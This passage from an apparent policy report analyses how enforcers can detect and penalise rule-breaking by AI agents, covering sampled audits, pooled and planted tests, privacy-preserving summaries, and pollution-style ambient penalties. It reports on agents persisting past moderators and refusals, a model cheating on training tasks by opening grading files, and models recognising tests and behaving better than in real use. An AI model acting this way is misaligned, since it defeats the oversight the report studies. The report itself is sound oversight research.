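Better detection can also push violators towards methods that nobody can see. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to divide between two methods, only one of which the defender can detect. Each method brings diminishing returns, and the attacker knows the defences. Spending on detection lowers the return from the detectable method, so the attacker moves effort to the other. The share of effort that goes to the undetectable method is

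1 ÷ (1 + (*a*ᴰ ÷ *a*ᵁ)ᵏ), where *k* = 1 ÷ (1 − *α*)

Here *a*ᴰ and *a*ᵁ are the returns from the detectable and undetectable methods, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when returns diminish more slowly. Suppose *α* is one half and the two methods are equally rewarding at first, so the attacker splits his effort evenly. One unit of spending on detection cuts the return from the detectable method to 37% of what it was, and the attacker then puts 88% of his effort into the undetectable method. Harm from the undetectable method rises by 33%, and harm from the detectable method falls by 82%.

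Total harm falls by about 25%, so detection still helps if all harm counts equally. Nagaraj and Lee emphasise the increase in undetectable harm because they assume that only the undetectable method causes irreversible harm. With these numbers, detection makes matters worse overall only if a unit of undetectable harm is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a unit of detectable harm. They do not estimate how much worse undetectable harm is in practice, and they describe all their parameters as illustrative.

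The assumption of fixed effort matters most for small violations. A diner whose assistant can no longer hold spare tables will probably book one, and the harm disappears. An agent with a task and a deadline may behave more like the attacker in the model. The agents on the German wiki and the UN site persisted when a moderator or a refusal blocked them, but there is no evidence that detection made them switch to methods nobody could see.

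Nagaraj and Lee consider monitoring decisive when someone can step in before a harm becomes permanent, as is often possible with excess queries or unwanted edits. For irreversible acts, they prefer to take away the agent's ability to perform them, as a trading firm does when it blocks any order above a set size.

A badly designed penalty can itself cause displacement. Some crawlers already disguise who they are. If a site fines only the crawlers it can identify, it gives them a reason to disguise themselves too. The site could reduce that incentive by fining crawlers that use their real names much less than disguised ones for the same violation, provided it sometimes catches the disguised ones.

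## Can violations be found without monitoring everything?

A fine deters only if the enforcer finds some violations, but the enforcer doesn't have to find them all. How much it must inspect depends on what it wants to show. It can show that a deployer's agents often evade a database's rate limit by checking a few hundred of their requests, but it has to check a particular request to show that that request evaded the limit.

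Inspecting a sample is not enough when every failure matters. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) mentions manufactured parts whose defects can cause disasters, so the inspector wants to remove every bad one. Stolen access keys are similar, because a theft that an audit misses can do as much harm as one it finds. But an enforcer can miss nearly all excess requests and still deter a deployer who sends them by the thousand, as long as it can show what that deployer usually does.

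### How many acts to inspect

Let *v* be the share of a deployer's acts that are violations, and *n* the number of acts that an auditor picks at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

Auditing 200 acts gives a 98% chance of finding at least one violation if 2% of acts are violations, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% are.

| Share of acts that are violations | Chance that 200 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
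|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | About 30,000 |

When violations are rare, an auditor needs roughly 3/*v* audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, where *v* is the violation rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to OpenAI's models. With 100,000 chats, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of chats.

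The formula does not include the total number of acts, so sampling saves a lot of work on large deployers. The New York steakhouse agent, at 200 requests an hour, would send 144,000 in 30 days. At ten seconds per request, a reviewer would need 400 hours to check all of them, but only 33 minutes to check a random sample of 200. The same 200 audits would be enough for a deployer with a thousand such agents.

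Sampling saves almost no work when a deployer's agent acts only rarely. Suppose a diner's assistant makes 50 bookings a year and one of them is a violation. An auditor who wants a 98% chance of finding it has to check 49 of the 50. If a platform instead audits one booking in 1,000 across all its users, it will check one of this diner's bookings about once every 20 years. A million such diners could do a great deal of harm together, and almost none would ever have a violation found. The platform could still measure the violation rate across all diners, or across those whose assistants run on one model. It could use that rate to make a case to the model's developer, but not to any individual diner.

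Sampling also fails when nobody can tell which acts belong to the same deployer. The agents on the German wiki made roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. In a random sample of 200 posts, each name would have about a 5% chance of appearing, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about any of them. But the shared Azure addresses suggested that the posts came from one operator, and if the auditor treats them that way, 200 posts are more than enough to assess that operator's conduct.

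### Random audits in practice

Finding one violation proves only that the rate isn't zero. If 4 of 200 audited acts are violations, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. For the steakhouse agent, that would mean 800 to 7,300 violations a month. An enforcer that wanted to charge for all of them could reasonably charge for 800, the low end of that range, or audit four times as many acts to roughly halve the interval.

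Even a low rate of reviewer error matters. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of innocent acts, a deployer that never breaks a rule still has an 87% chance of at least one flag in 200 audits. It gets two flags on average, while a deployer with a 2% violation rate gets about six. Checking every flag a second time, more carefully, solves most of this problem and takes little work because there are so few flags.

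*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such a two-stage audit, meant to catch a language model cheating on its tasks during training. Every one to three days, lightweight automated checks covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. They looked for signs such as attempts to open the grading files or a large cluster of sessions with identical scores. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors also reconstructed what the model had built and checked what it really did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Conditions were unusually good, since the auditors had full records of their own model and needed nobody's permission to read them.

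A cheap first check also helps with rare violations. Suppose that one act in 1,000 is a violation, and that a screening program selects 5% of acts, which include 80% of the violations. The violation rate among the selected acts is 1.6%, so 200 random audits of them have a 96% chance of finding at least one violation, compared with 18% for 200 random audits of all acts. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes such a screen because a single agent can produce dozens of records within seconds, and asking a language model to review them all is expensive. The screen initially selects every action that could change something or send information out, and the language model reviews only those.

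However, nobody inspects the other 95% of acts, so the number of violations the screen misses is unknown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors choose some cases by risk and some at random. Its audits test whether researchers understand the work that AI did for them, but the same arithmetic applies to looking for violations. If 25% of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The paper argues that when failure rates are low, auditors need risk signals to find problems early.

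OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. A separate model graded each final reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including "calculator hacking", which means using a web search just to do a sum. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a sample of 200 conversations would have a 7% chance of containing a case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 8,500 conversations.

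Each case is trivial, and few users would notice one, so a large sample is probably the only way to learn how common the habit is. But Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the interface that other companies use to run OpenAI's models. Their rates therefore apply to people chatting with the models and provide little evidence about the agents that firms deploy.

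### Pooled tests

One test on a group can sometimes replace tests on most of its members. Dorfman devised the method for the US programme that tested military recruits for syphilis during the Second World War. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, all of them are clear. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately. With groups of *n* men and a share *p* infected, the expected number of tests per man is

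1 ÷ *n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 ÷ *n* is each man's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that his group tests positive and he needs a test of his own. When 1% of men are infected, groups of 11 are best and need about 0.2 tests per man, a saving of 80%. The saving shrinks as the infection becomes more common:

| Share infected | Best group size | Tests per man |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
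| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |
| 15% | 3 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 |

Checking agents as a group saves work only if violations are rare and one check of the group takes less work than separate checks of its members. Reading logs as a group usually saves nothing, since eleven logs take eleven times as long to read as one. A meter that counts the group's total use can save work. Suppose a company's 11 agents reach a database through one connection, each agent may send up to 100 requests an hour, and the database counts only the connection's total. If the total for an hour is 100 or less, no agent can have broken the limit, and nobody needs to open a log.

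A total above 100 is harder to interpret, because one agent may have sent nearly all the requests or each may have sent ten. Dorfman discusses the same difficulty with chemical impurities, which average out when an inspector mixes samples. To be sure of catching every bad batch, the inspector must examine each batch in any group that could contain one. For the database, that means opening the logs of every agent in any group whose total exceeds 100, which saves work only if most agents stay far below the limit. Raising the threshold to 1,100 would miss an agent that sent 150 requests while the other ten sent 50 each. If the limit exists only to protect the server, missing that agent hardly matters, because the server's speed depends on the total.

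Correlated behaviour can reduce the number of tests that pooling requires, or make pooling useless. Suppose 11 of 1,100 agents are violators, and a group test always shows correctly whether a group contains a violator. If the violators are spread over 11 different groups of 11, the enforcer needs 100 group tests and 121 individual tests. If all 11 are copies of one model and sit in the same group, it needs 100 group tests and only 11 individual tests, so it helps to group agents by model or operator. But if a model update turns 30% of all agents into violators overnight, randomly formed groups of 11 require more tests than checking every agent separately.

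Group tests can also measure how common violations are without identifying anyone. If a share *X* of groups of *n* agents test positive, the estimated share of violators is 1 − (1 − *X*)^(1/*n*), according to *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*. For example, if an enforcer runs 100 tests, each on a group of 11 agents, and 10 are positive, the estimate is just under 1%.

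System-wide totals can also reveal a change in agents' behaviour. But in simulations reported in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), a monitor with a fixed standard raised false alarms as agents learned, while one that kept adjusting to normal change could miss slow change.

### Planted tests

A random audit can find a violation only if the agent has had an opportunity to commit one. A planted test creates that opportunity by adding a situation to the agent's real ones in which the tester knows which response would break the rules. For example, a website could use robots.txt to bar crawlers from a page that no reader needs, then count the crawlers that open it anyway.

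Planting test opportunities is much more efficient than random auditing when real opportunities are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an assistant's tasks involves a restaurant that forbids multiple bookings, and the assistant ignores the rule half the time. Only 0.05% of its tasks contain a violation, so 200 random audits have about a 10% chance of finding one. Ten planted tests would have a 99.9% chance. To estimate how often the assistant breaks the rule in real use, the tester must also know how often real opportunities come up, which they can learn from ordinary logs.

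Logs from an earlier agent are an incomplete guide to a new one because they cover only the situations the earlier agent encountered. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes choosing tests to cover the missing situations, and presents this as cheaper and less uncertain than relying on the logs alone.

The main weakness of planted tests is that an agent may recognise them and behave better than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that this could stop test results from predicting behaviour in real use. The institute compared its test scenarios with records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by artificial surroundings. A task that looks odd in a test would also look odd in real use, so the test may still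 be fair. Artificial surroundings are present only in the test, so the suspicion they cause can make the results a worse guide to real use.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial check that compares how often a model states that it is in a test during evaluations with how often it does so during real use. A much higher rate in evaluations suggests that the evaluations are unrealistic. A low rate proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

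Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. They take a conversation up to a user's message, delete what followed, and have a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its estimates of the rates were usually within a factor of two to five. But it predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real figure. For that model, it was also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

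Outsiders can use the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, though it measures the behaviour of chatbots far better than that of agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that the resulting estimates for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work as for the rest. Agents are harder to test because a test needs more than the plausible next reply that is enough for a chat. To test a booking agent, for example, it also needs a restaurant that answers, confirms bookings and runs out of tables.

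### Estimates from victims' reports

Victims can report harm without access to anyone's logs. If one victim in 20 complains, 500 complaints imply about 10,000 violations, but if one in 50 complains, they imply about 25,000. The reporting rate is rarely known, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the number of violations, such as chatbots that make complaining easier.

An enforcer can avoid this problem by choosing restaurants at random and asking each how many late cancellations it had. This gives a fair estimate of the total at low cost if most of them answer and keep decent records. It is also better evidence than a count from one software company's customers, who may differ from other restaurants.

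The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose volunteers find 30 websites that a developer's agents have misused, the developer's own review finds 40, and 12 sites are on both lists. The volunteers found 12 of the developer's 40 sites, or 30%. If they were just as likely to find the sites the developer missed, their 30 sites are about 30% of all the misused sites, so the total is about 100. This estimate would probably be too low, because agents with revealing names are easy for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

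Developers can look for complaints inside their own products. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models examine how users responded to a model to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. This works when the user is the one harmed. If an assistant reserves ten tables for one diner, the diner is probably pleased, and the restaurants are not in the conversation to complain.

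Reports miss harm that victims never notice, and they seldom identify the deployer. They are best at showing which kinds of harm are growing, so that auditors know where to look.

### Summaries that protect users' privacy

Developers hold the best records of what agents do, but those records contain a lot of private information about users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that let Anthropic study millions of conversations without staff reading them. A small language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The system then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another model checks the summary for private information.

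The system is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Some categories revealed breaches of Anthropic's usage rules, and the company passes such findings to the team that handles misuse.

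The system can mismeasure violations when a question is badly worded. It then puts conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake is hard to spot because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, so researchers should let Claude answer that nothing notable happened.

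The results can also omit rare violations. With a minimum group size of 50, one that occurred in 40 of 250,000 conversations would not appear, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. The pilot did not cover business customers or people who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. It was also slow and costly, with repeated legal and privacy reviews.

These protections do not guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and extracted medical histories from up to 65% of a set of invented patient chats. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not identify any. Anthropic considers attacks like the one on the local copy impractical against the real system, while Annamalai and colleagues think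 the company underestimates what an attacker could do. This disagreement is hard to settle without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Differential privacy provides one. A method is differentially private if its published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one user's data. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ only in one user's records. For a method *M* and every set of possible results *S*,

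P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise. Suppose 10,000 diners use the same assistant and 400 of them held spare tables last month. With *ε* = 0.1, the developer adds noise that lies between −30 and +30 about 95% of the time. It might publish 388 or 417, which is accurate enough to show a problem. Even someone who knew what the other 9,999 diners did couldn't tell whether the last one held spare tables, because each diner changes the true count by at most one.

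The same noise prevents an enforcer from identifying who committed a violation. If the enforcer asks whether one particular diner held spare tables, the true count is either 0 or 1, and noise of up to 30 in either direction hides it. A cleverer question would not help, because the guarantee covers every possible result. Repeating the question would eventually average out the noise, so the developer has to limit the number of answers. A hundred answers at *ε* = 0.1 can add up to *ε* = 10, which gives almost no protection.

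Differential privacy also makes large violators hard to measure. As *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes, a guarantee for each user requires a limit on how much each user can contribute to the results. Suppose one company's agents commit 10,000 violations. If the limit is one per user, 9,999 of them aren't counted. Raising the limit to 10,000 would count them all, but the noise added to the total would have to be 10,000 times as large, making the total useless. The developer could protect single acts instead of users. That would reveal the company's 10,000 violations, but it would also reveal the habits of a private person whose agent acts hundreds of times a day. Differential privacy is therefore best suited to violations that a great many deployers each commit a few times.

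Differential privacy is also harder to apply to written summaries than to counts, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged. *Urania* (2025) nevertheless offers a differentially private system for summarising chatbot use, so developers can now produce summaries with formal privacy protection.

### Records, links and the right to inspect

Each method depends on things that an enforcer may not have.

| Method | Records | Link from act to deployer | Right to inspect |
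|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Full records of the sampled acts | Needed to judge a deployer, but not a whole site | Needed unless the auditor owns the records |
| Pooled tests | A total for each group, then individual records where a group fails | Needed to act against the violator | Needed for groups that fail |
| Planted tests | The agent's response to the test | Needed to know whose agent responded | Not needed on the tester's own site |
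| Victims' reports | The victim's own evidence | Needed for a penalty, but not for an estimate | Not needed |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | Full records, which the developer holds | Removed on purpose | The developer's consent, or a law |

Records are often missing or unreliable. *Auditable Agents* (2026) examined six well-known public agent projects and concluded that such software usually lacks both the tools for an audit and adequate security. Agents must also be unable to alter their own records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes keeping logs in a separate system, where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones.

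Someone also has to keep the records long enough to see a pattern. Many companies want AI providers to check their prompts and delete them immediately. Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models in 2026 and began to keep the data for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports the company's argument that sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking one interaction at a time misses it. Small violations by many agents are spread out in the same way, although Anthropic was concerned with cyberattacks and other serious misuse.

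Customers objected, and in November 2026 Anthropic began letting businesses keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds a possible problem. Only the customer can see the data and decide what to do. That is reasonable when a thief has stolen the customer's password, but not when the customer's own agents are breaking rules at other people's expense, because the customer benefits from the violations and is the only one who can see the evidence. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and replies even from OpenAI while its models process them.

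The German wiki's moderator could not link an agent's act to whoever deployed the agent. Identifiers carried by agents could provide that link, if sites could trust the identifiers.

Website owners may inspect their own logs, but they need permission or legal power to see anyone else's. Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors to work inside AI companies for months, with access to source code, internal documents and plans. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding such auditors. The auditors could examine the agents that the companies run themselves, which caused most of the known incidents of 2026, but they would have no right to open records that customers hold under their own keys.

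## Can penalties be based on total harm when no culprit is known?

Environmental regulators face a similar problem when rain washes fertiliser off farmland. They can measure the pollution in a lake and list the farms around it, but they cannot tell how much came from each farm. Economists call this nonpoint pollution because it doesn't come from a single pipe that regulators could meter.

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, argues that the usual rules fail for farm pollution because the weather affects how much fertiliser reaches the water and inspecting every field would cost too much. Taxing something easier to see, such as soil loss, does not solve the problem, because the farms that lose the most soil don't necessarily pollute the most. She proposes making each farm's bill depend on the pollution in the water. This is an ambient penalty, which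 charges every member of a group based on the group's measured total rather than each member's own acts.

### Teams whose effort nobody can see

The idea comes from the economics of teamwork. If four partners in a law firm share its income equally and nobody can tell how hard each one works, an extra hour that earns the firm €100 brings only €25 to the partner who works it. Each partner therefore has a reason to free-ride.

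Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that an outsider can solve this problem with a scheme that does not balance the budget. For example, the outsider might pay each of the four partners €100 for every €100 the firm earns, and charge each a fixed fee for taking part. Each partner then gains the full value of an extra hour's work. The team can't do this alone, because it would have to pay out €400 for every €100 it took in. As Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) explain in *Collective versus Random Fining*, Holmstrom showed that under fairly general conditions no budget-balancing scheme produces the efficient outcome in equilibrium if the members care only about their average payoff.

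### Charging everyone for the whole harm

Suppose 100 deployers use the same database, each violation does €2 of harm, and a regulator can count violations but cannot trace them. If the deployers split the cost of the harm equally, a violation costs the deployer responsible only 2 cents. An ambient penalty instead charges every deployer €2 for each violation above a target, whoever commits it. Above the target, a deployer pays for the full €2 of harm from its own violation, so it commits one only if the violation is worth more than that to it.

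Suppose the target is 500 violations a month and the deployers commit 1,500. The extra 1,000 cause €2,000 of harm, but each of the 100 deployers owes €2,000, so the regulator collects €200,000. A deployer that committed no violations owes as much as the others.

If the charge applies only above the target, the incentive disappears below it, because the 400th violation costs nobody anything. Segerson's scheme can therefore also pay a subsidy of €2 to every deployer for each violation below the target:

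| Violations in the month | Harm compared with the target | Each deployer | All deployers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | €2,000 more | Pays €2,000 | Pay €200,000 |
| 500 | None | Pays nothing | Pay nothing |
| 0 | €1,000 less | Receives €1,000 | Receive €100,000 |

The subsidy keeps the incentive at €2 everywhere, but the regulator could end up paying €100,000 to prevent €1,000 of harm.

A lump-sum rebate reduces the bills without weakening the incentive. If the regulator expects 1,500 violations, it can promise each deployer €2,000 a month regardless of how many occur. If the forecast is right, the rebate cancels the penalty, but one more violation still costs each deployer €2. This has the same effect as raising the target to 1,500. Athanassoglou (2009), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy*, designed a more complex scheme on the same principle, in which nobody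 pays or receives anything once polluters behave as intended.

The regulator must fix the rebate in advance. If it instead divides the penalties it collects among the deployers, one more violation brings in €200 and each deployer gets its €2 back, so the penalty has no effect. If it first sets aside €2 for the victim, each deployer gets back €1.98 and bears 2 cents of the harm, the same as if the deployers had split the €2 equally.

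The regulator can also use a fixed penalty, which each member owes whenever the total exceeds the target, however small the excess. In Segerson's general scheme, each member pays

*t* × (*X* − *X*₀), plus *k* if *X* is greater than *X*₀

where *X* is the measured total, *X*₀ the target, *t* the charge per violation and *k* the fixed penalty. A negative result is a subsidy. If one more violation raises the chance of exceeding the target by *q*, it costs its deployer *t* + *k* × *q* on average. For example, if *q* is 1 in 1,000, a fixed penalty of €2,000 deters as well as a €2 charge, and the regulator never has to pay a subsidy.

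The regulator can also combine the two parts. With *t* at 2 cents and *k* at €1,980, a violation still costs its deployer €2 on average, but the subsidies for preventing one violation total only €2, the harm it would have done. But the regulator must then know *q*. Segerson thought that finding it for farms would take a model of each watershed. A database's regulator would need a good forecast of what everyone else's agents will do.

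An ambient penalty lets each member find its own cheapest way to reduce the harm. Farmers might avoid spreading fertiliser before a storm, and deployers might slow their agents down, rewrite the agents' instructions or switch to a model that commits fewer violations.

### Fining one member at random

Charging all 100 deployers for the same violation collects far more money than the harm is worth. In 1991 the economist Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed a scheme meant to balance the budget. The regulator pays polluters a subsidy for reducing pollution. If the group misses its target, the regulator fines one member at random and divides the money among the others.

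The fine does not deter a member who cares only about the average outcome. With 100 members and a fine of €9,900, each member has a 1 in 100 chance of losing €9,900 and a 99 in 100 chance of receiving €100. The average loss and the average gain are both €99, so they cancel out. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, showed that the scheme fails for firms that care only about the average but can work for firms that dislike risk enough. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, had proposed a harsher contract for people who dislike risk, which he called a "massacre" because it punishes everyone but one.

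Another economist, Kritikos, pointed out that random fines can also work if the regulator keeps the money. But to replace a charge of €2 on each of 100 deployers for every violation above the target, the regulator would have to fine one randomly chosen deployer €200 per violation. If violations exceeded the target by 1,000, that deployer would owe €200,000, which many could not pay.

### Laboratory tests

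Experiments suggest that ambient penalties control a group's total much better than its members' individual choices. John Spraggon tested them in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (2002) and used the same design in later work. Six players each choose a number from 0 to 100. A higher number earns a player more but adds to the group's pollution, which has a target of 150. In the tax and subsidy version, each player loses 0.3 points for every unit the group's total is above the target, or gains 0.3 for every unit it is below. A selfish player does best by choosing 25, whatever the others do.

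Without the penalty, selfish players would choose 100 each, for a total of 600. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007), groups that knew everyone's payoffs averaged a total of 158 with the penalty. But individuals often strayed from 25, and according to the 2002 study, players can owe heavy fines even when they make the right choice. For example, if five players choose 25 and one chooses 100, everyone pays 22.5 points. The five who complied end up losing 8.75 points each, while the sixth still earns 2.5. The sixth player would have earned 13.75 by complying, so the penalty does give the right incentive, but the mistake hurts the other players more.

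Unequal groups did worse. In the version with three large and three small polluters, the best choice was 50 for each large one and 0 for each small one, for a total of 150. These groups averaged 170 when they knew everyone's payoffs and 197 when they didn't know the payoffs or the size of the group. Each average comes from only three groups, and Spraggon found no significant effect of information on the totals. A group can also hit the target inefficiently. If all six choose 25, the total is right, but the group gets only 89% of the possible benefit because the large polluters cut too much and the small ones too little. An earlier study, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* (Spraggon, 2003), also found that unequal groups could reach the target, but with "substantial inefficiency and inequality."

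Alpízar and colleagues compared collective with random fines, using managers of Costa Rican coffee mills as well as students. They worked with pairs, so the results are a weak guide to large groups. Each player could cut pollution by 0 to 3 units, and the best outcome was for both to cut by 2. If the pair cut less than 4 in total, either both paid a fine or one of them, chosen at random, did. Averaging the five rounds of each game gives:

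| Players | First game | Pairs reaching the best outcome | Second game | Pairs reaching the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | Collective fine | 25% | Random fine | 60% |
| 21 pairs of students | Collective fine | 35% | Random fine | 47% |
| 16 pairs of students | Random fine | 36% | Collective fine | 59% |

Practice seems to have mattered more than the type of fine, since every sample did better in its second game. The formal test of this is doubtful because the counts for one sample appear to be copied from another, but the round-by-round results support the same conclusion. All the managers who paid a random fine made larger cuts afterwards, compared with about half of the students who paid one.

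In *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues let players talk freely, but without binding agreements, in half of the sessions. The published study, *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006), found that talking made fixed fines more efficient. A fixed fine creates an artificial threshold, and players who can talk can agree on what each will do to stay below it. With a tax and subsidy, players who could talk cut pollution too far.

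Spraggon's payoffs give players who can coordinate a reason to cut too much. If all six players choose 25, each earns 13.75 points. If they all agree to choose 0, each earns 50 points, mostly from subsidies, and anyone who breaks the agreement by returning to 25 gains only 1.25 points. When all six choose 0, the regulator pays out 270 points for an improvement worth 45. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) also found excessive cuts when players could talk, and showed that a regulator can correct for this by rescaling the tax, but only if it knows how closely the players are cooperating. If 100 deployers acted as one, the right charge on each would be 2 cents per violation instead of €2.

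### From farms to AI agents

Ambient penalties need a group whose membership the regulator knows. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) describes a limit on the number of sea turtles that Hawaii's swordfish fleet may catch by accident. The limit automatically applies to every vessel in the fleet. When a fleet exceeds a limit of this kind, regulators typically close the fishery. A fleet is easy to define, and a boat cannot easily fish in the fishery without belonging to it.

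Anyone can send agents to an open website, so the group that pays the penalty may not include the operator who caused the harm. Suppose an unregistered operator's agents commit 1,000 violations on the database, causing €2,000 of harm. The 100 registered deployers would owe €200,000 in total, and the operator would owe nothing. A competitor might do this on purpose. The penalty therefore makes sense only where agents must register before using the service and a company cannot register under several identities. It also needs a sensible definition of a member, because otherwise a company with 1,000 agents would pay the same as a person with one assistant.

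The regulator must also measure the right total. Wikimedia can measure the load on its query service, but that load includes queries from researchers and librarians as well as from agents that break the rules. If the regulator mistook a busy week among honest users for 1,000 extra violations, every deployer would owe an extra €2,000. Segerson accepts that polluters will sometimes pay more because of bad weather, since good weather will reduce their bills at other times. A large company could probably absorb the variation, but one bad month could bankrupt a small deployer.

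Finally, members must be able to influence the total and notice when they have. In theory, a charge per violation works the same in a group of any size, because a deployer's own violation always costs it €2. But in a large group, the deployer would hardly notice that €2. If each of a million deployers commits ten violations a month on average, and they vary independently, chance alone typically moves each deployer's bill by about €6,300 from month to month, compared with about €63 in a group of 100. A deployer facing swings of thousands of euros would probably leave the service before it investigated a €2 violation. With a million members, the regulator would also collect €2 million for every €2 of harm, which any government would find hard to defend.

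### Thousands of deployers or a few developers

The sums become much more reasonable if the regulator charges developers. If five companies trained the models behind all the agents, an overshoot of 1,000 would cost each of them €2,000 and raise €10,000 in total. A developer can also see how it affects the total. If its agents commit 4,000 violations a month and it halves them by changing the model, its bill falls by €4,000.

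When someone can trace a violation to a developer's model, an ordinary fine on that developer is enough, without charging the other four. An ambient penalty is useful for violations that nobody can trace. A traced violation would then cost the industry €2 and an untraced one €10, so the five developers would share an interest in agreeing on a way to label their agents.

Developers differ greatly in size, and the laboratory groups did badly when their members differed in size. A penalty based on total harm would charge a developer whose agents commit 1% of the violations as much as one whose agents commit 80%. The regulator could compensate the small developer with a larger fixed rebate. Lowering its charge per violation would weaken its incentive to prevent violations.

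Five companies can also talk to one another more easily than a million deployers can. The experiments suggest that this would help under a fixed penalty. But if the scheme includes a subsidy, the companies might agree to restrict their agents too heavily, which would hurt people with legitimate uses for them. The regulator can avoid that by leaving out the subsidy.

The closest parallel is *Pollution regulation for electricity generators in a transmission network* (Hernández Santibáñez, Jofré and Possamaï, 2021), which models contracts that cover each company's costs and penalise it according to total pollution. Its evidence comes from a simulation of a simplified Chilean market, in which the contracts reduced the growth in pollution by about 30% over three months.

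Segerson and Wu (2006) found that the threat of an ambient tax can be enough to make polluters cut back voluntarily, so a regulator may not have to impose one. This approach might work for a handful of developers who can quickly change their models, but each would have to believe that the others would act too.

A regulator that can measure each group's total separately can make the groups compete. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* describes a scheme in which the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. The regulator neither collects nor spends money, and in laboratory experiments contributions came close to the best possible level. For AI agents, the teams could be the customers of two rival models. The customers on each team would still be strangers to one another, and one team could look worse just because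 its customers do riskier work.

### When the innocent pay

The usual objection to ambient penalties is that they punish people who did nothing wrong. *Contracting for Nonpoint-Source Pollution Abatement* (1998) notes that everyone pays a collective penalty, including polluters who took measures to prevent the harm. Some participants in Alpízar and colleagues' experiment privately complained that random fines were unfair, because a firm that had met its own target could have to pay the whole fine. A rebate helps an innocent deployer only when the regulator's forecast is right. If a careless model update causes 1,000 unexpected violations, every deployer pays €2,000, including those that use a different model.

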